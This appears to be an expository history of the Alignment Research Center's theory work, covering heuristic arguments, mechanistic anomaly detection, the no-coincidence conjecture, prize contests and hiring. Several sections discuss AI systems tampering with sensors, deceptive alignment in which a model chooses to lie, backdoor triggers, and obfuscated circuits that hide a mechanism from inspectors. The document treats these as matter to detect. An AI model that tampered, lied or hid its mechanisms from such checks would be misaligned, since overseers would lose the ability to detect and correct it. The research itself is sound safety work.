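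Not every proof explains something, however. To prove that a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1, a person could check all 2ⁿ inputs one by one. Each check would seem to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it proves. The paper suggests scoring an argument π for a statement φ roughly as

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability of φ in light of the argument and |π| is the argument's length. A good explanation makes the fact likely and is short. The researchers thought the exact formula too crude, since some steps of an argument are more surprising than others.

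They also conjectured that every true mathematical statement has a deductive argument that makes it plausible. For example, in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave remainder 1. The explanation, found many decades later, is that prime powers as a whole should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must lean toward 3. The three researchers believed that most well-studied patterns of this kind already have an explanation, and that the rest will get one. They saw no way to prove the conjecture. ARC later stated a version of it for circuits.

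### Checking for the normal reason

Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu, described heuristic arguments as essentially a way of formalizing what a mechanism is. ARC needed this for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags inputs on which a model gives its usual output for an unusual internal reason. Christiano described the method in the Alignment Research Center's post of 25 November 2022, using the diamond in the vault:

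1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find a heuristic argument that explains why the network so often predicts this appearance on those scenes.
3. When the network predicts the same appearance in a new scene, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.

The appearance of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to fit together, the views from different cameras have to be consistent, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Something in the network's weights must produce this pattern, and an explanation has to identify it. The fact that the network learned from real videos doesn't count as an explanation, because it doesn't show how the weights turn an input into a prediction.

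Ordinary anomaly detection is a search for unusual inputs, whereas ARC's version is a search for unusual processing. A model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way and a strange input normally.

Suppose the normal explanation for the picture is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if a thief feeds the cameras a false picture, because they no longer pick up that light. If the thief instead swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even a fake that matches the original atom for atom would not fit the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here the thief caused a large disturbance and arranged for everything to look the same afterward.

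In practice, the explanation of the trusted data may include tampering, because a good predictor gives tampering some small probability. Christiano proposed leaving out parts of the explanation. The developer picks a number ε larger than the share of the behavior that tampering could account for in the trusted data. The method considers every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on that data. If any of these fails to account for the new prediction, the method flags that prediction.

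For example, suppose 90 percent of the safe appearances in the trusted data occur because nobody touches the diamond, 9.9 percent because a guard stops a thief, and 0.1 percent because of tampering. With ε at 1 percent, the method can leave out tampering but not the guard, so it flags only tampering. If thieves are rare and the guard also accounts for only 0.1 percent, the method can leave out both, so it flags a successful defense as well as tampering. Christiano considered this a severe problem for a system meant to invent new ways of protecting the diamond.

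He suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, both when nobody touches it and when the guard succeeds. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to deceive each one separately. The method would therefore flag a new scene if it found a partial explanation that accounted for each reading but not for their agreement. ARC set this idea aside until it had a clearer definition of an explanation.

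Christiano hoped that the same method would catch deceptive alignment. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post, he described a model that decides each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers. During training it always decides to tell the truth, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the world vary. A partial explanation can replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training data. When the model decides to lie, this explanation no longer accounts for its answer, so the method flags the answer. The developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that input. Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could tell the right answer.

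Ramana Kumar, a commenter, suspected that an explanation might cover both the honest cases and the dishonest ones. For instance, a group of circuits might track objects correctly on the training data but do something subtly different elsewhere. Christiano answered that this would not be a problem as long as some other explanation covered the training data but not the new case. He doubted that a real counterexample existed and asked for one. Kumar also objected that the approach was unfalsifiable, since it seemed to define a model's knowledge by which explanations apply. Christiano replied that people could look for two clearly different mechanisms that no heuristic argument can distinguish and, once an algorithm existed, test it on cases such as backdoors. Over the following year, ARC looked into whether such mechanisms exist.

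### Backdoors as the first test

The post's first suggested research problem is *backdoor attack detection*. An attacker trains a model f to do some task on clean data and to output large numbers on a separate set of inputs, the triggers. The defender is given the model and the clean data, and has to recognize the triggers at run time.

This problem has practical advantages over the vault. The attacker has built two different mechanisms into the model, so researchers know the right answer and can check whether a method works. They can also plant backdoors in very small models. Christiano admitted that a backdoor is more artificial than the cases he ultimately cared about. For more natural examples, he suggested language-model outputs with two possible causes, such as a character in a story who screams from fear or from excitement.

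The problem becomes hard if the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. When a reader asked why a defender couldn't memorize the known triggers, Xu answered that the defender has to commit first. Christiano wrote that if defenders could reliably win this game, it would change his view of how well people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. The defender also commits first in ARC's formal game of 2024.

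Christiano predicted that run-time detection would be far easier than the static detection required in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose task he expected to be very difficult.

ARC was already working on the run-time problem. It reported that about a third of its research went into formalizing heuristic arguments and another third into using them for anomaly detection. The anomaly detection work was then focused on backdoors in models where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training data. Covariance propagation already explains the normal behavior of these models, so the remaining task is to determine whether that explanation also covers a suspicious input. The third problem was finding explanations in the first place, and Christiano thought there was a good chance it had no solution.

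### Where the problem came from

Christiano wrote that he first encountered backdoor attack detection in two machine-learning papers and expected the problem to be older. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether pictures of what a network responds to can reveal that it is abnormal. The Caricatures technique detected every backdoored model, while Integrated Gradients detected 17 percent of them. No technique detected the networks trained on blurred faces or with missing data. The test is closer to static detection because its goal is to identify abnormal models rather than abnormal inputs.

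Du, Jia and Song's *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) comes closer to ARC's version. They added noise during training to limit how much any single example could influence the model. A model trained this way fits rare examples poorly, so a large error on an example suggests it is an outlier. They developed the method for data such as system logs and then extended it to backdoor attacks. The method uses the model's error and doesn't examine how the model computes its answer, so it is not mechanistic anomaly detection.

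Neither the post nor its comments mention the theorem of Goldwasser and her coauthors, and the paper on the presumption of independence doesn't cite it. The plan that backdoors were meant to test is also older than the theorem. The plan's core idea, examining the reasons for a model's consistent behavior, was already ARC's favorite approach in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. By November 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on that approach. The contribution Christiano claimed to the backdoor problem was a reason for people worried about catastrophic misalignment to care about it.

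ARC was using cryptography by then, though. The footnote on obfuscation relies on the definition of iO from Barak and his coauthors and on a proof technique that Brent Waters published in 2015. It describes a circuit C′ that differs from C on a single input. No efficient inspector can tell the two apart after obfuscation, so C′ is in effect a backdoored circuit. ARC used it to make a point about proofs and did not connect it with the backdoor problem in the post.

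Christiano may still have known about the theorem. He had trained in the theory group at Berkeley, where two of the theorem's four authors worked, and he expected static detection to be very difficult, which agrees with the theorem. But he pointed to a machine-learning competition to support that expectation, when the theorem would have been the obvious support. This suggests that ARC came to backdoors through its own search for explanations and through machine learning, though the evidence is modest because the post was informal and had few references.

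## Late 2022 and 2023: whether obfuscated computations can be explained

Christiano had asked Kumar for a case in which no explanation separates a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones. At the end of 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he described the closest he had come to finding one himself, an example from number theory.

A function can output 1 through one mechanism on some inputs and through a quite different mechanism on others. Christiano asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell which mechanism produced the output on a given input. Under ARC's "plan A", there would be, as long as the two mechanisms were different enough. ARC's method would then require no information about sensor tampering except that it is not the normal mechanism.

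### Prime numbers and their impostors

The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. It takes a random number a below n, computes the remainder of aⁿ on division by n, and passes n if that remainder is a. Every prime passes. Almost all composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a.

The smallest composite number that passes the test is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat proved that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a^560 leaves remainder 1 on division by each factor that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If a factor does divide a, both remainders are zero. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, they also do on division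 by 561. So 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 happen to divide 560, whereas a prime passes because it has no factors other than 1 and itself.

In this case, a better test, Rabin-Miller, can tell the mechanisms apart. It keeps halving the exponent. With a = 2, both 2^560 and 2^280 leave remainder 1 on division by 561, but 2^140 leaves 67. Since 67² = 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. This shows that 561 is not prime, because the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime p are 1 and −1. If p divides (x − 1)(x + 1), it must divide one of the two factors.

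Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a test that Carmichael numbers couldn't pass. Christiano imagined people before then using an AI system to search for a large prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number without anyone noticing. Similarly, if no efficient algorithm can distinguish good outcomes from tampering, a search for good-looking plans could return one for tampering. Christiano found this situation extremely weird, since the model in some sense couldn't distinguish the two cases. He thought people should try to prevent it even if they didn't want to call it an alignment failure.

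He put the chance at about 20 percent that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favor, every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he knew of had a known efficient test to tell them apart. But he gave this little weight, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for others to look for counterexamples. The claim would also have to hold for every circuit, including those that arise in number theory and physics, and very few claims that broad are true. Some known circuits also detect a hidden structure without revealing it. The Fermat test, for example, usually detects that a number is composite but doesn't find its factors.

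His other reason for doubt was that a test might exist but be much harder to find than the mechanism. A learning process that discovered the Fermat test would not thereby discover Rabin-Miller. He saw more hope in another test, which replaces the number a with the expression a + X, where X is an unknown, and checks whether

(a + X)ⁿ = a + Xⁿ

when all coefficients are reduced to their remainders on division by n. This holds for primes and, in the simplified form that computers use, usually fails for composite numbers. It looks like the Fermat test with one part changed. If a learner could specify the change with fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself needs, finding the better test might be no harder than finding the original. Christiano had no general way of doing this. He said that success on this one example would make him meaningfully more optimistic, because it seemed the most hopeless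 case.

### What else would fail

If some mechanisms can't be separated efficiently, the problem extends well beyond ARC's own method. The proposals in its 2021 report are meant to reward a reporter for honest answers, but no reward can teach a network to do something that no efficient algorithm does. Interpretability has the same problem, because understanding a model in some other sense would still not reveal which of its predictions involve tampering. *Debate*, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, fails if the best plans come from an opaque predictor that neither side can question, although the result may be a weak system rather than a dangerous one.

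Christiano suggested three ways around the problem, though he had not worked out any of them. First, developers could install so many independent sensors that deceiving them all would be harder than doing the job properly. He disliked this option because the most capable AI systems would still "want" to tamper, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. Second, developers could make the sensors just strong enough that nobody could fool them by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes plans rather than in the one that predicts their results. Third, they could define what it means for an AI system to know what is going on, then check that it does. He also said the problem might be manageable for a long time, perhaps even with AI systems well beyond human ability.

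### The key to an obfuscated circuit

In a comment on the post, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" could mean two things. It could mean that a particular model has an efficient algorithm that tells, for each input, which mechanism is at work. Or it could mean that a single efficient procedure can take any model and produce such an algorithm. ARC would need something like the second, since somebody has to find the algorithm for each new model.

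Christiano replied that the literal version of the general procedure was implausible, because it would also have to work on obfuscated circuits. But he argued that this was acceptable, because whatever process found the obfuscated circuit should be able to find the key to it just as easily. So he allowed the procedure an extra input, an *advice string*, provided the string is roughly no harder to learn than the model.

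The argument is strongest when an engineer writes a readable circuit and then runs it through an obfuscator. The readable circuit and the obfuscator's random bits make a good advice string, because anyone can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same scrambled circuit. Snoogle, the dishonest contractor in the cryptographers' example, also holds a key to its own backdoor but won't give it to the bank. Christiano's reply therefore helps only a developer who controls the whole training process. ARC's later theorem that nobody can efficiently defend general circuits concerns a defender without such advice.

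It is less clear that ordinary training produces a key. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, without necessarily producing a readable version first. A developer can save every step and rebuild the model from that record, but the record is only useful as a key if some efficient algorithm can use it to tell the model's mechanisms apart.

A process can also create a lock without having the key. Anyone can pick a random thousand-digit number, which will usually have large factors that nobody can find. A network containing that number could behave differently whenever its input is one of those factors. This example is not very threatening, because anyone who sees such an input can recognize it by division, and because nothing in training favors a behavior that never affects the error. Christiano's reply would fail if a scrambled computation improved the model's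 predictions and gradient descent found it directly in its scrambled form. He had no argument that rules this out, and he told Benton that he was still worried about the step from individual models to a general procedure.

### From Gowers's principle to a conjecture

In 2023 ARC turned its belief that explanations exist into a precise conjecture about circuits. Eric Neyman, who coauthored ARC's paper on the presumption of independence, presented the conjecture publicly in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had asked why mathematicians are often confident of things they can't prove. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but if 3 made up 11 percent of the digits, mathematicians would expect a reason. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that outrageous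 coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, though the reason need not be a proof.

ARC's version concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that the whole circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

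- for every C with the property P(C), there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

ARC suggests making a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of their eight possible values. The wiring between layers is random.

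To see how unlikely P(C) is, treat the circuit as a completely random rearrangement. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also does. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, there are about a trillion inputs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so a typical circuit has about a million matches. The chance that a circuit has no matches is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's recipe gives fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of this size, so we should not expect any of them to have the property by luck.

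Some circuits do have the property, though. A simple one flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The estimate is wrong here because the circuit isn't a random rearrangement. According to the conjecture, every exception has some structure of this kind, and the verifier needs only a short string to recognize it.

ARC tried several simpler versions before this one. It began with random networks that connect three groups of n points and have far more triangles than expected. The corresponding principle is true, but for a dull reason. If a network has far too many triangles, some point must belong to far too many of them, so that point is all the advice needs to contain. ARC then considered circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle those without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1.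 Many natural kinds of random circuit also output the same bit almost everywhere, so the property wouldn't be surprising. Reversible circuits avoid this because they never map two inputs to the same output. Violations of P(C) are also too rare for a few test runs to find one.

The choice of gates still matters. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips one bit if two others are both 1. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so it can never have the property. If the conjecture covered only such circuits, it would be trivially true.

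### What the 99 percent allows

It is easy to show that a circuit lacks the property by giving an input that ends in n zeros and whose output does too. There is no obvious way to show that a circuit has it. *NP* is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, and *coNP* is the class for which every "no" has one. The question of whether C has the property P(C) belongs to coNP, and ARC showed that it is as hard as any question in that class.

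Any circuit D that gives a yes-or-no answer can be used to build a reversible circuit C that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 but none if D(x) = 1. If D ever outputs 1, C leaves some input that ends in zeros unchanged, so it lacks the property. If D never outputs 1, C always flips z, so it has the property. (ARC's footnote states this last step the wrong way round.) A verifier that made no mistakes would therefore give short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1, which would imply that NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC.

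The 99 percent clause lets the verifier make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit ignores the first n bits and thoroughly scrambles the remaining 2n. Only 2^n different cases matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. There may be no way to tell which of these circuits have it. But very few random circuits ignore a third of their input, so the verifier can accept every circuit that does. The advice only has to give a reason why the property might well hold, which is much less than a proof.

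The figure of 99 percent is somewhat arbitrary. When readers asked about it in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC replied that it was a lazy choice that made the conjecture bold without claiming too much. ARC also suggested that the conjecture would probably still hold with any fixed error rate above zero, though a lower rate might require longer advice or more computation.

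### Random circuits and obfuscation

The estimate of e^(−2^n) assumes that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random rearrangement. This assumption also goes back to Gowers, who proved in 1996 that random reversible circuits with enough gates behave almost randomly on any small set of inputs. He also implicitly conjectured that a polynomial number of gates makes them *pseudorandom permutations*, the reversible counterpart of pseudorandom functions.

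Much less than this is enough to show that the property is rare. If the outputs for any two inputs are close enough to independent, the number of matches has mean 2^n and variance of about the same size. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of no matches to about 2^(−n). *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) credits William Gay and colleagues with proving that the outputs are nearly independent. ARC had said that it would have to abandon its conjecture if the property turned out to be common.

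Cryptographers are interested in the same circuits as a way to obfuscate programs. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues try to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation by repeatedly replacing short stretches of a reversible circuit with equivalent ones. They compare this to heating a material until it loses its original arrangement. They show that, if a new assumption holds, a method for obfuscating random circuits of limited length would be enough to obfuscate all circuits.

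The assumption concerns a circuit split into two parts, C₁ and C₂. A random circuit R, followed by R in reverse, is inserted between them, so that the two insertions cancel. A random longer circuit that computes the same thing then replaces "C₁ followed by R", and another replaces "R in reverse followed by C₂". The assumption is that no efficient observer can distinguish the combined result from a random circuit of the same length that computes the same thing as the original. Canetti and colleagues warn that the assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to generate these random equivalents efficiently. They offer candidate methods for the random circuits, without a proof that these are secure.

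Even if this kind of scrambling works, it would not necessarily refute ARC's conjecture. Suppose somebody scrambles a circuit that behaves like a random rearrangement except for a hidden rule that enforces the property. The result still has the property, and perhaps no efficient observer can see why. But the person who scrambled it can write down every replacement. Each one is easy to check, so the verifier can use the list to trace the scrambled circuit back to the original and its rule. Without such a record, the advice could still explain the scrambled circuit by including the original, provided the original was much smaller. The verifier could then check that the two agree on a sample of inputs. Since there are far fewer small circuits than large ones, most random circuits should have no small equivalent that would pass this check.

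In these examples the advice exists, but an outsider cannot find it efficiently. The conjecture requires only that the advice exist. Christiano's reply to Benton also requires that a training process could find the advice about as easily as it found the model, so the conjecture, even if true, would not be enough for ARC.

### Attempts to refute or strengthen it

ARC acknowledged in the comments that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Disproving it would be difficult, because if NP = coNP, then a verifier that makes no mistakes exists, and the conjecture is true as long as the property is rare. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP are different. That would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field, by showing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't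 be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

One reader argued that nobody could exhibit a proven counterexample. That would require describing an infinite family of circuits and proving that every member has the property. The proof would have a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as the advice for each circuit in the family. Neyman replied that this applies only to explicit examples, and that somebody could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without saying which one.

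Another reader objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that many simple programs behave as they do for no reason shorter than running them. ARC answered that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. The reader predicted that any formal system of heuristic arguments would run into the same limits as formal proof. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied that the principle doesn't apply to every odd fact. If it takes 10 bits to specify a coincidence that has a 1 percent chance, there are 1,024 such specifications, and about ten of them should come true by luck. Only coincidences much less likely than this need a reason. Hilton's reply answers the example of a program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, since some program was bound to, but it doesn't show that every sufficiently unlikely coincidence has a reason that fits in a polynomial number of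 bits.

*refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, records several failed attempts to find a counterexample. One used logical formulas made of many random clauses. Most of these formulas have no solution, and proofs of this are usually exponentially long, at least in the kinds of proof mathematicians have analyzed. But a random formula with that many clauses is expected to have no solution, so there is no coincidence to explain. The notes nevertheless conclude that the principle probably holds for many "squishy" systems and fails in general.

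When asked why a circuit picked at random from all those with the property should have a short explanation, Neyman said that ARC had looked at small circuits and the reason they had the property was immediately obvious. This experimental evidence is weak support for the conjecture, because a circuit with few gates has little room for a complicated reason. Neyman agreed that the question was open for large circuits.

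*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), posted that March, tries to show that the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. A circuit is an impostor if it lacks the property but the verifier accepts it with some advice. That advice, together with an input that violates the property, is a short proof that the circuit is an impostor. Standard complexity theory then provides an efficient translation f that turns every impostor into a circuit without the property, and every other circuit into one with it. The improved verifier requires advice for both C and f(C). Circuits with the property still pass, but an impostor passes only if the original verifier also wrongly accepts f(C).

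If at least a fraction δ of the impostors fail this second check, the error rate falls from 1 percent to at most (1 − δ) percent. Repeating the process m times lowers it to at most (1 − δ)^m percent. With δ = 1/2, ten rounds bring it below 0.001 percent. This doesn't prove that NP = coNP, because the advice and the running time may grow very quickly as the error shrinks. The author took the result as a reason to be somewhat more doubtful of the original conjecture, and was inclined to think it false.

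The argument's weak point is its assumption about δ. The verifier's 99 percent guarantee covers random circuits, and translated circuits are not random. In ARC's construction, for example, C copies the blocks x and y to its output. Almost no random circuit does this, so a verifier could accept every circuit that does and still meet its guarantee. The second check would then catch no impostors. The post suggests that a chain of several translations might remove such patterns, but it doesn't prove this. Hilton still welcomed the argument as a bound on how the resources required might depend on the error rate.

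### From circuits to neural networks

ARC cares about the conjecture because it wants to completely explain another surprising fact, that a trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. One reader asked whether "the network has memorized a compressed copy of the data" would count as an explanation. ARC tentatively answered that an explanation would contain many facts the network had learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Such an explanation could be very large.

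The conjecture doesn't directly imply that such explanations exist. A reader proposed a version for language models, in which the surprising property is a low average error on some kind of text. But a verifier could confirm a low average error by running the model on sample texts, without learning anything about how it works. The same flaw led ARC to give up its early version about circuits that always output 1.

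John Dunbar, at the University of Texas at Austin, and Scott Aaronson, Christiano's coauthor on quantum money, looked for a better starting point. They asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, as random reversible circuits appear to do. The answer depends on the *activation function* σ, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. They show that in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as layers are added if and only if σ is nonlinear and E[σ(z)] = 0 for a standard normal z.

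To prove this, they follow the correlation k between a unit's values on two different inputs. The next layer turns k into

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where the numbers aⱼ describe the shape of σ and a₀ is its average, E[σ(z)]. If a₀ isn't zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated. The common ReLU function, which outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise, raises a correlation of 0 to about 0.32 in one layer, and further layers push it toward 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from its output makes the average zero. A small correlation then shrinks by about 27 percent with each layer.

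For these networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence to explain, which is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. The theorem uses an approximation that ignores some effects of limited width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem also covers only random weights, whereas ARC wants to explain trained networks.

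Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a side on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, and somebody finds an accurate verifier, they would count that as evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, they would expect unexplainable circuits to be common and some to turn up inside AI models. ARC has said that a refutation might lead it to change its research direction, but it had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while when it published it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

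## How the center hired theorists, 2021 to 2026

Eric Neyman, who presented the no-coincidence conjecture, came to ARC from a doctorate in theoretical computer science, though ARC did not set out to recruit people with that training in particular. At first Christiano looked for people who enjoyed inventing training methods and finding situations where those methods fail. By mid-2023 ARC wanted mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, including those who had never worked on AI.

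### From counterexamples to theorems

When the Alignment Research Center advertised for researchers in early 2022, its research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. They hoped to hire one or two more people that year and to grow significantly over the next few years. They pointed applicants to the report on eliciting latent knowledge and wanted to hear from anyone who was excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like the ones in it. Creativity, experience proving theorems and having thought a lot about alignment were advantages. A broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science also helped, because ARC often took its test cases from those fields.

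ARC also offered prizes for ideas about the same problem. It received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

By 12 June 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it had spent about a year on heuristic arguments and was "coming up against concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science". A strong theoretical background was therefore more important than in the previous hiring round, and ARC said that experience in alignment didn't matter. It still accepted applications from people with no research record.

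The examples of ARC's work in this call range from purely mathematical questions that an outsider could start on immediately to informal discussions of what counts as explaining a pattern. Much of the work fell in between, such as repairing cumulant propagation, the algorithm that sometimes estimates the average of a square as negative. ARC did not ask for cryptographers in either call, although by June 2023 Christiano had been worrying about obfuscated circuits for at least half a year.

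### Tests, visits and pay

In 2022 candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at the office in Berkeley. ARC also liked to arrange a longer trial, but accepted that many people couldn't manage one.

By 2023 the hiring process began with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a half-hour non-technical call and then a day on site. ARC paid candidates for their time where it could. It also turned the longer trial into a regular visiting researcher position, which lasted one to three months so that both sides could judge the fit. ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to join full-time. It would also hire people directly, but probably only those with a research record that outsiders could easily assess.

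Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, depending on experience. ARC had given the same range in 2022, when interns earned $15,000 a month, and gave it again in 2025.

### A prize for filling in a matrix

In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, on 3 May 2023, Christiano offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two mathematical problems, both of which can be understood without knowing anything about AI. He was trying to reach people who were not willing to change jobs, whom job advertisements mostly miss.

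The problems come from the fault in cumulant propagation. In the example described earlier, the algorithm went wrong by setting the unknown covariance of X and Z to zero. Written as a matrix, with c for the unknown value, the covariances are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | c |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | c | 0.9 | 1 |

The variance of every combination of X, Y and Z is at least zero if and only if c is between 0.62 and 1. A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* if vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v. Here v lists the weights of X, Y and Z in the combination, and vᵀMv is the combination's variance.

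Filling in one gap is easy, but a heuristic argument covers only a few of a neural network's huge number of covariances. In Christiano's second problem, the solver receives an n × n matrix A and a list of m positions, and must find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions, in about nm steps (ignoring logarithmic factors).

The matrix AAᵀ is a correct answer, but computing all of it takes too long. Each entry requires n multiplications, so computing the m listed entries takes about nm steps. With n = 1,000 and m = 5,000, that is 5 million multiplications, compared with about half a billion for the whole matrix by the ordinary method. ARC asked for a consistent way to fill in the remaining entries in almost no additional time. The other problem was to decide, equally quickly, whether a partly filled matrix has any positive semidefinite completion.

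A solution could be an algorithm or a proof that none exists, and the proof could rely on any hardness assumption already in the literature. Christiano also promised smaller prizes for partial progress and for anything that helped ARC realize it should give up. If a solution became a significant part of a paper, ARC would invite the solver to be a coauthor.

### What came in

The post drew more than 50 comments. One reader welcomed a well-defined problem that mathematicians could work on without "so much vague speculation and philosophy". Another claimed the completion problem was very likely NP-hard, but withdrew the claim after looking more closely at the proof he had relied on. Other readers found awkward special cases, and Christiano changed the problem statement to exclude them.

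The most useful comment concerned precision. An algorithm that works with rounded numbers can guarantee only that no combination has a variance below −ε, for some small ε. ARC wanted the running time to grow with the logarithm of 1/ε, so that going from three correct digits to six would only double it. If the time grew in proportion to 1/ε, the same improvement would take a thousand times as long. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos pointed out that filling the gaps with zeros gives a matrix that is mostly zeros, and that the running time of the known fast methods for testing such matrices grows in proportion to 1/ε. This suggested, but didn't prove, that ARC's goal was out of reach, and Christiano came to suspect the same. He kept the contest open until the end of September but advised people not to start work on it.

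The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received no complete solution for its matrix completion prize. In *Matrix completion prize results*, posted on 20 December 2023, Christiano announced three awards of $500. One went to Bagchi and Stavrianos, another to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, and the third to Shalev Ben-David for connecting the question to a known quantity, the gamma-2 norm. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution.

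ARC also changed what it wanted from a heuristic estimator. Neyman had proved that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can have ARC's other desired properties and also respect every proof that a quantity is non-negative for all inputs. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of a circuit's inputs make it output 1, and complexity theorists generally think that some of these problems have no efficient solution. ARC therefore accepted an estimator that could imply a negative variance for some combinations, provided it corrected the estimate whenever somebody gave it a proof for a particular combination.

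Less than three weeks later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions whose running time depends polynomially on the precision. Christiano had guessed that this weaker result was possible but challenging. By then ARC no longer expected its estimators to need the property behind the prize.

The contest gave ARC an outside check on a difficult question for $1,500, a tiny fraction of what it had spent on prizes in 2022. But the approach works only for problems that are self-contained and precisely stated, and in its June 2023 call, ARC described the matrix problems as unusual in both respects. An outsider also can't tell whether ARC will still need the answer once it is found. ARC has since returned to larger prizes with a contest to improve its methods of estimating the outputs of random networks.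 The later rounds offer at least $100,000 in total.

### Who came, and from which fields

Jacob Hilton had become ARC's third permanent theorist by June 2023. He has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, on interpretability, and on how performance changes with a model's size. The biographies in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for applicants to a research training program, describe several of the people who followed him:

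- Victor Lecomte did a doctorate at Stanford, working on computational complexity and other parts of theoretical computer science, before he turned to AI safety.
- Mike Winer is a statistical physicist who studies how large numbers of objects with simple rules produce effects such as magnetism.
- Wilson Wu had already worked on understanding neural networks. One of his earlier approaches used compact proofs about what a network does, and another used singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn.

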